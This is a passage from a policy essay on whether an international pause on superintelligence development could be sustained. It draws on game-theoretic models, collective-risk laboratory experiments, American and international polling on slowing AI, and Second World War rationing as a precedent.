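Zero on this scale means total defeat by a rival that keeps its AI under control. *C* therefore measures how much worse catastrophe would be than defeat, relative to how much better victory would be than defeat. A leader who thought extinction incomparably worse than living under a rival would have a very high *C*, while one who thought the two about equally bad would have a *C* near zero and would race.

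### When governments disagree about the danger

Roussel and colleagues assume that both states hold the same view of the danger, and leave differing beliefs to later work. Their formulas can still be used to work out the effect of a disagreement. Suppose *C* is 3 for both governments, but one thinks a racing winner has only a 5% chance of losing control. If racing brings the same gain in speed as before, this government will race, because it expects 0.65 points from racing against a rival that pauses and 0.50 from pausing with it.

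The other government still believes that the risk is 15%. It knows that its rival will race, so it must choose between pausing alone, worth −0.19, and racing too, worth −0.03. In this example, the less worried government decides the outcome for both, because the other would have kept a mutual pause but races if its rival does.

If the states are evenly matched and the winner takes everything, a government should match a rival's pause only if it estimates the risk from racing at more than about 0.39/(1 + *C*). This threshold is just under 10% when *C* is 3, which is close to the chance of extinction that many experts give, and 3.5% when *C* is 10. Two governments that accept the experts' estimate could therefore choose differently because one fears defeat more than the other.

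The worried government could try to keep its rival in a mutual pause by offering trade concessions or threatening sanctions. In the example, the sceptical government expects to gain only 0.15 points by breaking the pause, so a concession or sanction worth slightly more than that would be enough. The worried government would have reason to offer more, since it values a mutual pause 0.53 points above a mutual race. The coalition MIRI imagines, in which one great power is convinced and the other hesitates, might begin this way. But the worried government would need to know whether its rival had stopped.

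### Why a long pause is harder to keep

A state decides only once in this model, but states in a long pause would have to keep deciding to stay in it. Repetition can help them cooperate, because a state that cheats this year can expect the other to retaliate next year.

Suppose a mutual pause is worth 3 points a year to each state and a mutual race is worth 1. A state that breaks the pause gets *T* points that year, and both states race from then on. Each state values next year's points at a fraction *d* of this year's. Keeping the pause is then in its interest if

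*d* ≥ (*T* − 3)/(*T* − 1).

If cheating brings 5 points, states can keep the agreement as long as they value next year at least half as much as this year. If it brings 9, they must value next year at least 75% as much, and if it brings 21, at least 90%. If the payoff from cheating keeps growing, any state that values next year less than this year will eventually cheat. For states that value next year 90% as much as this year, a payoff that began at 5 points and grew by 10% a year would become too tempting after about 15 years.

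The pause might not last even that long. If both governments could foresee that it would fail in year 15, neither would have anything to lose by cheating in year 14. Knowing that, neither would have a reason to hold back in year 13, and so on back to the first year. A fixed end date is risky for the same reason if a race will follow it. This reasoning may not apply if governments don't know when the temptation to cheat will become too strong, or if they expect researchers to meet the exit condition first.

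The temptation to break a pause could grow over time because computers improve while AI development is paused. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) studies a pause between a leading country and a follower that starts six months behind. Both countries' computing power doubles every six months throughout. If the follower secretly resumed work on the first day, it would need 12 months to reach the level at which the leader paused. If it waited two years, it would need only 5.7 months, so the leader would have much less time to notice and respond.

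Countries can deter cheating by monitoring each other more closely, but monitoring costs money. In Gan's main example, the necessary monitoring becomes too expensive to be worthwhile after 18.9 months. The limit rises to 25.5 months if both countries carry out matching safety research and can verify it. It rises to 31.8 months if monitoring costs half as much. If monitoring costs twice as much, cooperation is not viable even on the first day. All these periods are much shorter than the five-year pause in Plan A.

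Gan chose the inputs for illustration, so the exact months mean little. The finding that the time to respond shrinks is more credible, because it follows from the growth in computing power. A treaty that also stopped that growth would preserve more of the response time, although improvements in training methods would still shorten it. Gan treats each review of the agreement separately, so the model does not test whether governments that expected the agreement to collapse would leave early.

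Retaliation only deters cheating if the other state can still retaliate. A country that secretly built a superintelligence it could control might be beyond punishment. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) similarly argues, using a simple model of two blocs, that an agreement is more stable when a defector cannot build a large lead. If inspectors could check compliance almost continuously, a cheating state might have to complete a decisive move within hours. Governments that thought a state could act that quickly would have good reason to distrust the agreement.

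### The collective-risk dilemma

These models assume that governments calculate their interests correctly. To see what people do, the biologist Manfred Milinski and colleagues introduced the *collective-risk dilemma* in 2008, a game in which a group risks losing everything unless its members together pay enough. Six students received €40 each. In each of ten rounds, every player anonymously paid €0, €2 or €4 into a shared account. If the account reached €120, the players took home whatever they had left. If it fell short, they faced a 90%, 50% or 10% chance of losing it all, depending on the version of the game.

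An equal share of the target was €20, half of each player's money. The table compares a player's expected payoffs if everyone paid that share and if nobody paid anything.

| Chance of losing everything | Everyone pays €20 | Nobody pays | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | €20 | €4 | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | €20 | €36 | 0 of 10 |

Higher risk brought more cooperation, as the argument for a pause predicts. But half the groups failed when the risk of loss was 90%, even though everyone could have been five times better off by paying. Each player had a reason to pay a little less and hope that someone else would make up the difference. In a later experiment with the same risk, 60% of six-player groups reached the target on their first attempt (Milinski, Hilbe and colleagues, 2016, *Humans choose representatives who enforce cooperation in social dilemmas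 through extortion*).

The players in the bottom row were right to refuse, because spending half of one's money to remove a 10% chance of losing it is a bad bargain, although spending 2% would have been a good one. In this game, a group interested only in money should pay whenever the fraction it must give up is smaller than the chance of losing everything. The result therefore does not show that people would refuse to act on a 10% risk of extinction. For AI, the danger matters only in relation to what people would have to give up for a pause, so disagreements about the size of that sacrifice could weaken support as much as disagreements about the risk.

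### When nobody knows where the threshold is

Milinski's players knew that they needed €120. With AI, nobody knows which level of capability would be dangerous, or how much restraint would be enough. The economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg tested the effect of such *threshold uncertainty* in 2012. Players who knew where the threshold was almost always cooperated to avoid crossing it, and uncertainty about how much damage crossing it would cause made little difference. Cooperation collapsed when players were unsure where the threshold was.

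A variation on Milinski's game shows how uncertainty about the target can give players a reason to pay less. If players know that the target is €120 and each has agreed to pay €20, a player who pays €19 makes the whole group fail. With a 90% risk of losing the money they have left, that player's expected earnings fall from €20 to €2.10. Suppose instead that the target could be anywhere from €90 to €150, with every amount equally likely. The players could still remove all the danger by paying €25 each, leaving each with €15. But a player who paid €24 would raise the chance of missing the target by only one in 60. That player's expected earnings would rise to €15.76, while the combined expected earnings of the other five would fall by about €1.13.

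Every player has the same temptation to contribute less. If all of them acted only out of self-interest, contributions could settle at about €17.60 per player, and the group would miss its target nearly three-quarters of the time. Uncertainty about the threshold makes each contribution seem almost unnecessary, although every one would be essential if the threshold were known.

A company deciding whether to train a slightly better model would be in a similar position. The advantage would be obvious, while the extra risk of disaster from that one step might look tiny. Many companies and governments could each take steps that seemed reasonable alone but together crossed the threshold for disaster. Alarming evidence about superintelligence in general would not solve this problem, because developers could accept it and still believe that the next model was safe.

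Governments could create an artificial threshold by setting a compute ceiling. The ceiling would have an exact value, and inspectors could determine whether a developer had exceeded it. Crossing it would not by itself cause a catastrophe, so the ceiling could replace the missing threshold only if other governments reliably punished anyone who crossed it. Governments would also need to revise it as training methods improved, and each revision could reopen the argument about how much risk was acceptable.

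Barrett and Dannenberg's other result is more encouraging for supporters of a pause, because governments might not need to agree on exactly how bad an AI catastrophe would be. They would still need to agree that it would be very bad and that it was close enough to justify acting.

### What small sums and students cannot show

Most players in these games are university students who can lose only a few tens of euros, usually money that the researchers have just given them. None of them fears for a child's life, gives up a career or worries that a rival will conquer their country. The results therefore can't show how much people would sacrifice to survive. Players may be careless with money they have just received, or generous because they have so little to lose.

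A single session also can't show whether people would keep to a pause for 30 years. The players have no time to grow old, elect new leaders, or forget why they agreed. They usually can't lobby, hide their actions, or change the rules, as companies and governments can. The experiments are more useful for comparisons. If researchers change one rule and similar groups behave very differently, the change probably matters, though its effect outside the laboratory could be larger or smaller.

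In *Evidence from a long-term experiment that collective risks change social norms*, Szekely, Lipari and colleagues (2021) recruited 286 people for one of the longer experiments, which ran online for 30 days. Every day for 28 days, each player received 100 points and joined a new group of six that had to spend 300 points in total to protect the rest. Groups reached this target 75% of the time when missing it carried a 90% chance of losing that day's remaining points, and 48% of the time when the chance was 60%.

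Szekely and colleagues also asked the players what they expected others to pay and what they thought others considered right. Shared expectations were stronger when the risk was high. After two weeks the researchers raised or lowered the risk and found that the stronger norms eroded less easily. By the same process, a pause that began in a period of great fear might continue after some of that fear had faded. *Co-evolution of behaviour and beliefs in social dilemmas* reports that the experiment was repeated in Spain in 2020.

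Four weeks is still a tiny part of a pause lasting decades. The players also started over every morning, whereas a failed pause might allow no second attempt.

### Group size, inequality and promises

Small groups find it easier to avert a shared loss. In *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks*, Wang, Jusup and colleagues (2020) tested groups of three, seven and eleven students in Kunming, China, with a 50% chance of losing everything. Some groups played in silence, while in others players could tell one another how they felt about the game and what they expected by answering up to five yes-or-no questions between rounds.

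| Group size | Success without communication | Success with communication |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Just over 50% | Over 90% |
| 7 | Over 30% | 60% |
| 11 | About 10% | About 20% |

Even this limited communication roughly doubled the success rate in the larger groups. Silent groups tended to give up once they fell behind, while groups that could communicate kept contributing. When the communicating groups failed, they usually failed narrowly. The committed free riders did not contribute more as failure approached, so the improvement came mainly from people who were already willing to help.

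These results favour an agreement that starts with the United States and China over one that needs many governments to act together. That advantage might fade during a long pause. As training became cheaper, more countries could build dangerous systems, and the agreement would have to include ten or twenty countries, which is harder to achieve than an agreement between two.

The two founders would also have unequal amounts to lose. Tavoni, Dannenberg and colleagues (2011), in *Inequality, communication, and the avoidance of disastrous climate change*, had a computer make everyone's payments for the first three rounds. In the unequal groups, it took €12 from each of three players and nothing from the other three, so half the group was richer when players began choosing their own payments. In some groups, players could also announce how much they planned to pay, without being held to it.

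Without pledges, five of ten equal groups reached the target, compared with two of ten unequal groups. With pledges, seven of ten equal groups and six of ten unequal groups succeeded. With only ten groups of each kind, the gap without pledges could easily be chance, but the players' choices help to explain it. In successful unequal groups, the rich paid an average of €3.17 in the first free round, compared with €2.06 in failed ones. The poor would not make up for rich players who held back. In answer to a question, 90% of the poor agreed that the rich should pay more, but only 62% of the rich did.

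Later experiments suggest that a group can avert a shared loss and still divide the burden unfairly. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* describes games in which players started with between €20 and €60, and *When Fairness Is Not Enough* found that the poor contributed disproportionately. An arrangement that people regard as unfair might be harder to sustain through years of politics than through ten rounds in a laboratory.

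The United States leads in AI, which makes it the rich player in this comparison. By stopping, it would give up a larger advantage than China would, and it might have to make the first visible concession before China trusted the agreement. American negotiators could reasonably object that a country with more to lose has already offered more by agreeing to stop. So the two governments might disagree about what a fair share was, even if both wanted a pause.

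### Leaders who answer to voters

Representatives would negotiate a pause on their citizens' behalf. To study the effect of acting for others, Milinski and colleagues divided groups of 18 students into six "countries" of three. One member of each country, its representative, made all its payments while the other two watched. The groups played three games at a 90% risk of loss. After the first and second games, each country could re-elect its representative or choose another.

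In the first game, a computer picked the representatives at random, and only a third of the groups with representatives reached the target, compared with 60% of groups in which six people played for themselves. After that game, voters tended to re-elect representatives who had paid less than those they voted out. But by the third game, groups in all versions had improved, and 67% of them reached the target.

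The groups succeeded partly because many fair players paid extra when selfish players kept paying too little. The researchers call this extortion, because the selfish players left everyone else to choose between covering the shortfall and risking a loss for all. In just over half of the games, the fair players covered the whole shortfall.

During a pause, countries could make up for one another in this way only with money. One government could pay more than its share for inspections, or compensate another for its companies' lost profits. But if one country secretly built a superintelligence, the pause would fail no matter how much restraint the others showed, whereas Milinski's groups needed only to contribute enough in total. A negotiator who demanded a discount might therefore do little harm, but one who demanded an exemption for military research could defeat the purpose of the pause.

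Some supporters of a pause hope that smaller AI accidents would persuade governments to act before a catastrophe. An experiment by Milinski and Innocenti in *Climate extreme events and climate change are enforced by extortionate freeriders* gives reason to doubt this. In 2023, 540 students in Nottingham, England, played the six-person game with £40 each. Some groups had to meet extra targets in rounds 2, 4, 6 and 8, and everyone in a group lost money each time it missed one. Each loss was £1 in one version and rose from £1 to £16 in another.

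Groups paid more just before each deadline and less afterwards. Most missed at least one intermediate target, and groups with these targets reached the final one about as often as groups that faced no earlier losses. Free riders barely responded to the warnings. A player's behavior in the first round was a good predictor of their behavior over the whole game, and groups with too many free riders failed whether or not they had been warned.

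A major AI accident could still influence governments more than losing a few pounds influenced the students. The students already knew the rules and the size of the risk, so they learned nothing about the final loss from the early ones. Governments that had dismissed the danger could learn from an accident that it was real. An accident would have less effect on a government that already understood the danger and was counting on others to deal with it.

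### Benefits that arrive decades later

People who make sacrifices for a pause may not live to see all of its benefits. A 2013 experiment led by the environmental scientist Jennifer Jacquet tested the effect of delaying a reward. Six players each had €40 and could keep whatever they did not contribute toward a shared target of €120. If they reached the target, each would also secure another €45, but if they missed it, they had a 90% chance of losing that sum.

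Some groups would receive the €45 payments the next day and others seven weeks later. For a third set of groups, the researchers would spend the money on planting oak trees, which would benefit mostly other people over several decades. *People don't put a high value on climate protection* (Max Planck Society, 2013) gives the results.

| When the reward would come | Average group contribution | Groups that reached €120 |
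|---|---|---|
| The next day | €108 | 7 of 10 |
| Seven weeks later | €83 | 4 of 10 |
| Over decades, through oak trees | €57 | 0 of 11 |

In the oak-tree version, the reward came later and, as the Long Now Foundation notes, in a different currency, because players gave up a personal cash payment in exchange for a public benefit. This version therefore cannot distinguish impatience from a preference for one's own money over trees. The seven-week version is a better test of delay, and it suggests that even a short wait can weaken cooperation.

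*Delayed Gratification Hurts Climate Change Cooperation* (Jacquet, 2013) also points out that one of the oak-tree groups collected €116, and that the players were anonymous and could neither reward nor punish each other. Groups whose members cared about their reputations might have done better. *Activating the legacy motive mitigates intergenerational discounting in the climate game* (Hurlstone, Price and colleagues) found that people discounted the interests of future generations less after the researchers had evoked their wish to leave a legacy.

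A personal stake can help too. In *Having a stake in the future and perceived population density* (Chang, Kristensen and colleagues, 2021), players left more for the next generation when they had a 50% chance of being that generation themselves. The effect disappeared when they also heard a recording of people chatting, perhaps because it made them feel part of a large crowd in which their own choice counted for less.

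The start of a pause might resemble the next-day version more than the oak-tree version. Someone who expected superintelligence within five years would be protecting their own life by supporting a pause. Thirty years later, people might see the danger as distant, and older voters would be giving up possible medical advances mainly for the benefit of the young. Each further year of the pause could increasingly seem to benefit strangers, even if the danger had not changed.

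### Votes that bind everyone

A society can sometimes protect later generations despite a selfish minority. *Cooperating with the future* (Hauser, Rand and colleagues, 2014) tested this with a game in which successive groups of five shared a pool of 100 units. Each player could take up to 20. If the group took no more than 50, the pool refilled for the next group. If it took more, every later group got nothing. Each group had an 80% chance of being followed by another, and only later groups could benefit when players took less.

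When Hauser and colleagues had players decide individually, 68% took a fair share of ten units or less. But only four of the first 18 pools that could have passed to a second generation did so, and none lasted to the fourth. When each group voted instead, and every player received the median of the five votes, all 20 pools survived in every generation.

Simple probability accounts for much of the difference. If 68% of people are fair, the chance that five random players are all fair is about 15%, but the chance that at least three are is about 81%. Voting also raised the share who chose ten units or less to 88%, probably because fair players no longer feared that others would take advantage of them. At that level, almost 99% of groups would have a fair majority.

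An 80% chance of having successors is generous, and players who took a fair share gave up only half of what they could have taken. When the researchers made later generations less likely, or lowered the amount that a group could safely take, voting still worked much better than individual choice. Each ten-point cut in the safe amount reduced a pool's chance of survival by about 15 percentage points. A majority that would accept a modest sacrifice for its successors may reject a larger one, so the sacrifice a pause requires could matter more the longer the pause lasted.

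Voting failed when it did not bind everyone. In another version, three players had to follow a vote among themselves while the other two took what they liked. Hauser and colleagues simulated 15 generations by repeatedly sampling the players' decisions. About 84% of pools survived when the vote bound all five players, compared with 1.5% when it bound only three.

Other ways of representing the future may also help. *Intergenerational sustainability is enhanced by taking the perspective of future generations* describes an experiment by Kamijo and colleagues in which three-person groups made more sustainable choices when one member had to speak for later generations. A country could try something similar by requiring an official to represent future citizens whenever the government reviewed a pause.

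Within a country, an ordinary law can work like the median vote in Hauser's game, holding reluctant companies to a rule for as long as most people support it. A majority vote among countries has no such force. Neither the United States nor China would let other governments outvote it on superintelligence, so a country that refused to join a pause would be as free as the two players the vote didn't bind, unless the other countries were able and willing to stop it.

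## Surveys of what people say they would accept

A long pause would need voters' support. In 2026 most Americans told pollsters that AI was moving too fast. Fewer wanted it to stop, and pollsters rarely asked what people would give up to stop it.

The AP-NORC Center, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and a research institute at the University of Chicago, interviewed 2,140 American adults from 24 to 28 September 2026, shortly after leaders of several AI companies called for a slowdown. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% thought AI was developing too quickly and 8% thought it was developing too slowly. Democrats were more worried about the pace than Republicans, by 76% to 54%. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten adults considered it extremely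 or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About half said the same of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer of competing with China.

A week earlier, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) had reported that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. Worry about AI, support for a slowdown and support for a stop are different opinions, though news stories often treat them as one. None of them shows that a person would accept the sacrifices a pause would require.

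### How worried people are

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, found that 38% of Americans were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI could potentially threaten human survival. Because the wording included "potentially", even someone who put the chance of extinction at 1% could reasonably be very concerned.

For a Politico poll, the London polling company Public First asked 2,064 American adults online from 13 to 15 September how large the risk was that advanced AI could destroy humanity. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17% called it almost certain, 20% called the risk significant and 26% called it moderate. Taken literally, "almost certain" is a much higher probability than the 10% that many experts give. Some people who chose that answer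 may have been expressing strong unease rather than a forecast they act on.

Many Americans also worry more about other risks from AI. When Quinnipiac asked which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose AI agents acting on their own. Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in Minnesota, told Ortutay and Sanders that his main concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks. A pause would do little to protect his job, because companies could keep using the self-driving systems they already had.

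Concern was widespread well before September. In 2023, 49% of Americans said AI was developing too fast, according to *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey*. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) put the figure at 63% in February 2026. It was 71% in a May Economist/YouGov poll, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026). These pollsters used different samples and answer choices, so small differences between their results mean little. But AP-NORC's 64% in September was almost the same as Pew's figure seven months earlier, which suggests that September's warnings did little to change opinion about AI's pace. Quinnipiac likewise found little change since March in the share who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives.

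Pew has also repeated one question in the same words. In June 2026, 52% of adults felt more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, compared with 50% a year earlier, but the difference is too small to distinguish from chance (Pew Research Center (2026)). Attitudes can also improve. Gallup (2026) found that Americans' views of AI had become more positive for two years before they worsened, especially among young adults.

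Opposition was still widespread a month after the AP-NORC poll. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reported on 30 October that over half of voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI, though a month is a short time for judging whether concern will last.

### Slowing AI or stopping it

Support for a stop depends heavily on what other options people are given. The polling company Verasight asked 1,509 American adults about a temporary pause on AI that could outperform humans at most tasks, "until stronger regulations are in place". It found 67% in favour and 16% opposed (*A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support*, 2025). Soon afterwards, a Future of Life Institute (2025) survey of 2,000 adults found slightly less support, just under two-thirds, for an immediate pause until developers had proved advanced AI safe.

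In Politico's poll, people could choose either a pause, on the grounds that AI was already "good enough", or continued development, on the grounds that advanced AI could bring significant benefits. Quinnipiac offered four choices, including a slowdown.

| Poll | Choices | Share who chose a stop |
|---|---|---|
| Verasight, July–August 2025 | Favour or oppose a temporary pause | 67% |
| Future of Life Institute, September–October 2025 | Support or oppose an immediate pause | 64% |
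| Politico, September 2026 | Pause, or continue for the benefits | 48% |
| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | Four options, including a stop and a slowdown | 30% |

Different pollsters ran these surveys, so the table is not a controlled experiment. But the choices probably explain more of the drop than the dates do, because concern about AI did not fall between the 2025 and 2026 polls.

In the Quinnipiac poll, 30% chose a stop and 47% chose a slowdown, so the median respondent wanted a slowdown. A government that followed that respondent would adopt something closer to Plan A than to the halt that MIRI proposes. Those who chose a stop had not agreed to a long one, because the option was to stop "until their safety can be evaluated", which might take a few months for some systems.

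A stop could still win majority support if a slowdown were unavailable, for example because inspectors could enforce only a complete halt. The result would depend on how people who had preferred a slowdown divided. Politico's two-way question, which found 48% for a pause and 31% against, gives a rough idea of how they might. But 63% of the same respondents saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity. At least 15% of all respondents therefore saw such a risk and did not choose a pause, even though the question mentioned no personal sacrifice.

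Respondents may distinguish less sharply between a slowdown and a stop than policy researchers do. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, 64% supported an immediate pause and 73% supported slow, heavily regulated development, so at least 37% supported both. They may have wanted a pause first and careful development later, or they may just have endorsed anything that sounded cautious.

The institute campaigns against superintelligence, so readers might suspect its questions, but Verasight's similar result suggests that the institute's sponsorship did not determine the outcome. The AI Policy Institute, another advocacy group, polled 1,007 likely voters in June 2026. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that they chose mandatory safety and security standards over every alternative offered. Companies that met the standards could continue their work, so this result is better evidence of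 support for regulation than for a pause.

Wording affected the answers even in early polls. In 2023, YouGov told people about prominent supporters of a pause on certain kinds of AI research, then found 58% to 61% support for one. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, used more neutral wording and found about 51% in favour and 25% against. It warned that people might be giving "pseudo-opinions" on a question they had hardly considered. Most of the support remained with the more neutral wording, which is a good sign for advocates, but a campaign by AI companies against a real bill would be a much harder test.

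None of these questions specified how many years a pause would last. Congress could pass stronger regulations within a year, while proof that advanced AI was safe might take decades. The Verasight and Future of Life Institute polls used these two conditions for ending a pause, yet support was almost the same in both. Respondents may have paid little attention to how long either condition would take to meet.

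### Opinion in other countries

Americans are unusually worried about AI. When Pew surveyed 25 countries in 2025, 50% of adults in the United States and 50% in Italy were more concerned than excited about it. The median across the countries was 34%, and the share in South Korea was only 16%.

*Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a survey in nine countries, asked people to rate statements about AI from 1 to 7. British respondents gave statements about its risks an average of 5.39 and statements about its benefits an average of 4.37. The risks included existential threats, unemployment and the manipulation of voters, so the average does not measure how much people feared for humanity's survival.

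China matters most, because no pause could last long without it. Ipsos found in 2024 that 83% of Chinese respondents thought products and services using AI had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% of Americans. Ipsos polls online, and its Chinese sample is more urban and better educated than the country as a whole. The question was also about AI people might use today, and someone could like chatbots and still want to ban superintelligence. No poll comparable to Quinnipiac's appears to have asked the Chinese public about a slowdown or a stop.

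China's leaders do not face competitive elections, so they could join a pause without majority support and maintain it through public discontent. But they would also be under less pressure to join. The American government might face impatient voters at home while negotiating with a government whose citizens had never asked for a pause.

### Attaching a price to a pause

Some polls have hinted at the drawbacks of slowing AI development. Quinnipiac found that 86% of Americans would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development". But many respondents wanted development to slow down, so for them this was hardly a sacrifice. In Axios' *Americans to business* (2025), only 23% wanted companies to develop AI quickly to achieve breakthroughs if this meant making mistakes. The question mentioned a drawback of speed but not the harm that waiting could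 cause, such as a patient dying before a cure arrives.

In a December 2025 Fox News poll of registered voters, eight in ten preferred careful AI development to manage risks, and two in ten preferred rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China (Balara 2025, *Fox News Poll*). A voter could choose the careful option while assuming that the United States would stay ahead anyway. A stricter question would have asked whether that voter would still choose caution if China then took the lead.

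No published survey appears to have measured how support for a pause changes as its drawbacks grow, whether those are lower income, later medical advances or a Chinese lead. GovAI (2019), a research centre on AI governance, had already concluded in its early survey of American attitudes that communicating the dangers of a race with China requires explaining the policy trade-offs.

Support for climate policies falls as they cost households more. In late 2018, AP-NORC asked Americans whether they would support a monthly fee on their electricity bills to combat climate change, and 57% supported a fee of $1 but only 23% supported $40. Michael Bechtel and Kenneth Scheve ran a more careful test in 2013, asking people in France, Germany, Britain and the United States to compare climate agreements whose features the researchers varied at random. Support again fell as household costs rose, but it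 was higher when more countries took part and when countries that missed their targets faced a small penalty. Researchers could use the same method to test whether voters would accept a costly pause more readily if China joined it.

The answers would also depend on how researchers described the cost. Suppose a pause cut yearly income growth from 3% to 2%. After 20 years, people would be about 18% poorer than without the pause, but 49% richer than when it began. Both descriptions are accurate, but the second would probably win more support for a pause, so opponents would have reason to use the first.

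### Trading liberty for safety

Researchers know more about whether people will give up freedoms in an emergency. Darren Davis and Brian Silver surveyed more than 1,400 Americans between November 2001 and January 2002, soon after the 11 September attacks. They asked people to choose between protecting civil liberties and accepting limits on them to prevent terrorism. Slightly under half said they would give up some liberties, but support varied greatly from one measure to another.

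People who felt more threatened were more willing to give up liberties, as the argument for a pause would predict. But people who distrusted the federal government were less willing to do so, however threatened they felt. Black Americans were also much less willing than white or Latino Americans, which Davis and Silver thought might reflect their long struggle for those rights.

Americans became less willing to give up civil liberties as the September 11 attacks receded. In September 2001, 55% told Pew that the average person would have to give up some civil liberties to curb terrorism. By 2011, only 40% said so. Yet Congress, which had passed the Patriot Act soon after the attacks, renewed its main surveillance provisions in 2006 and 2011. The law remained in force after much of the public mood behind it had faded, as Higgs's account of emergency powers would suggest. A pause might survive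 a similar loss of enthusiasm if its opponents remained less organised than its supporters, but AI companies would be much better organised than most critics of the Patriot Act were.

Marcella Alsan and colleagues studied the same trade-off during COVID-19, using roughly 550,000 survey responses from 15 countries, including China and the United States. Many people were willing to give up civil liberties to protect public health, and people more worried about their health were more willing. People with less income or education tended to be less willing. They may have had more to lose from restrictions, or less reason to expect officials to use emergency powers fairly.

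People's willingness to accept limits fell gradually during the first year of the pandemic and then levelled off. Those who were more worried were more willing, and this link stayed about as strong throughout. The levelling off is better news for a long pause than a continued decline would be, but a year of data is not enough to infer how willing people would be in the tenth year. People could also see the danger from COVID-19 in hospitals and death counts, unlike the danger a pause would guard against.

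Most people would lose far less freedom under a pause than they did in a lockdown, but trust would still matter, because voters would have to believe officials who said the danger remained. In the AP-NORC poll, 39% of Americans trusted neither party to handle AI.

Distrust of AI companies, by contrast, tends to go with more support for restrictions. Quinnipiac found that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of these companies. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) measured support for slowing AI and for banning advanced AI on separate scales. People who trusted the government tended to support such restrictions more, while people who trusted AI companies tended to support them less. Support for a pause could therefore drop if the government lost credibility, even if nobody became less afraid of AI.

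### From answers to behaviour

Stated willingness does predict some behaviour. Alsan and colleagues found that people's answers about civil liberties matched what they did when given a chance to act, such as by signing petitions, donating or seeking out contact-tracing apps. Surveys are also useful for comparing groups and for finding which features make a policy more or less popular.

Surveys are less reliable as measures of how much people will sacrifice. A 2005 review of 28 studies by James Murphy and colleagues found that people typically said they would pay about 35% more than they did pay when real money was at stake, and in some studies the gap was far larger. Those studies mostly concerned modest sums and immediate payments, whereas someone who supports a pause in a poll is guessing how they will feel years later, possibly while a relative is ill with a disease that better AI might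 have cured.

This gap between what people say and what they do would matter less for a pause, because most people would only have to vote for governments that maintained it, which they could do without feeling strongly about AI.

But weak support might not be enough against determined opposition. Polls usually count mild and strong preferences equally, whereas an investor facing large losses may spend heavily to end a pause that most voters favour only slightly. In Verasight's poll, 36% of Americans strongly favoured a temporary pause and 31% favoured it somewhat. The second group's support would be easier to lose once the drawbacks appeared.

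## Sacrifice and rationing in the Second World War and after it

Unlike surveys of what people say they would give up, the Second World War shows what they did give up when they thought an enemy might conquer them. The British and American governments sent millions of men to fight, told factories what to make, and limited how much butter or petrol a household could buy. Britain kept rationing food for nine years after victory, so its experience is the closest test of whether a society will maintain restraint after the danger has passed.

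### What the war took from people

American defence spending rose from 1.6% of output in 1940, by the historian Tassava's figures, to 37.5% in 1945, according to *Costs of Major U.S. Wars*, a Congressional Research Service report (Daggett, 2010). As a share of national income, which is a smaller total than GDP, military spending in 1943 was close to half in the United States and more than half in Britain, according to *Costly cogs of war* (Times Higher Education, 1998). The economic historian Mark Harrison found that Britain had moved 38% of its national income from civilian to military use in two years (*The economics of World War II*, 1998).

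Britain and the United States both conscripted men, and from December 1941 Britain could also conscript unmarried women in their twenties. According to Higgs in *Wartime Prosperity*, about 12 million people, roughly 18% of the labour force, were serving in the American forces by 1945, most of them under duress. About 400,000 Americans and 450,000 Britons died.

The number of Americans who owed federal income tax rose from 4 million in 1939 to 43 million in 1945, and the top rate reached 94%. The US government froze most prices at their March 1942 level. It also stopped companies from making cars and refrigerators for civilians, and rationed petrol, mainly to save the rubber in tyres. Britain rationed butter, bacon and sugar from January 1940, then added meat, tea, cheese and many other foods. In 1942 it stopped issuing petrol for ordinary private motoring.

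American civilians gave up less than the war's share of output suggests, because output was growing so fast. Tassava reports that, after inflation, output rose from $88.6 billion in 1939 to $135 billion in 1944. If the war took 40% of the larger sum, about $81 billion remained for everything else, only 7% less than in 1939. Americans ate more meat than before the war, and department stores had record sales. The official figures probably overstate how well civilians lived, since the quality of goods fell and some families had to pay illegal prices. Most Americans at home went without new cars, but the people who fought bore by far the heaviest losses.

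Americans also made few of these sacrifices before Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941. *The U.S. Economy in WWII as a Model for Coping with Climate* (Rockoff 2016) describes how neither the government nor the tyre companies would pay for a large stockpile of rubber, although most of the country's supply came from Asian plantations that Japan could cut off. Carmakers argued that they should keep making cars until they had to switch to weapons. Britain introduced conscription in May 1939, four months before it entered the war, but only after Germany had taken over most of Czechoslovakia. A pause on AI would have to start before any such attack, because its supporters fear that nobody would survive the first one.

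### Equal shares and enforcement

British ministers promised everyone a fair share at a controlled price, and even the king had a ration book. Early in 1942, government interviewers asked 4,577 people about food rationing, and all of them approved of it in principle, according to MOI Digital's *Attitudes to Rationing*, an official report on wartime opinion. A unanimous answer to a government interviewer in wartime deserves some suspicion, but a separate survey that summer found that 91% of 2,530 housewives approved (Wartime Social Survey's *Food Schemes*).

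The main reason people gave for accepting rationing was fairness. They found it easier to accept a small ration if nobody else had more. Many also remembered the queues and soaring prices of the First World War, and saw rationing as partly a benefit because it protected them against a repeat.

Housewives were less happy with a scheme that gave some families priority. Shops were supposed to sell oranges first to people with children under five, but the rules were loose. Only 47% approved, and 39% disapproved or had criticisms. Even among those with a child under five, about a quarter disapproved.

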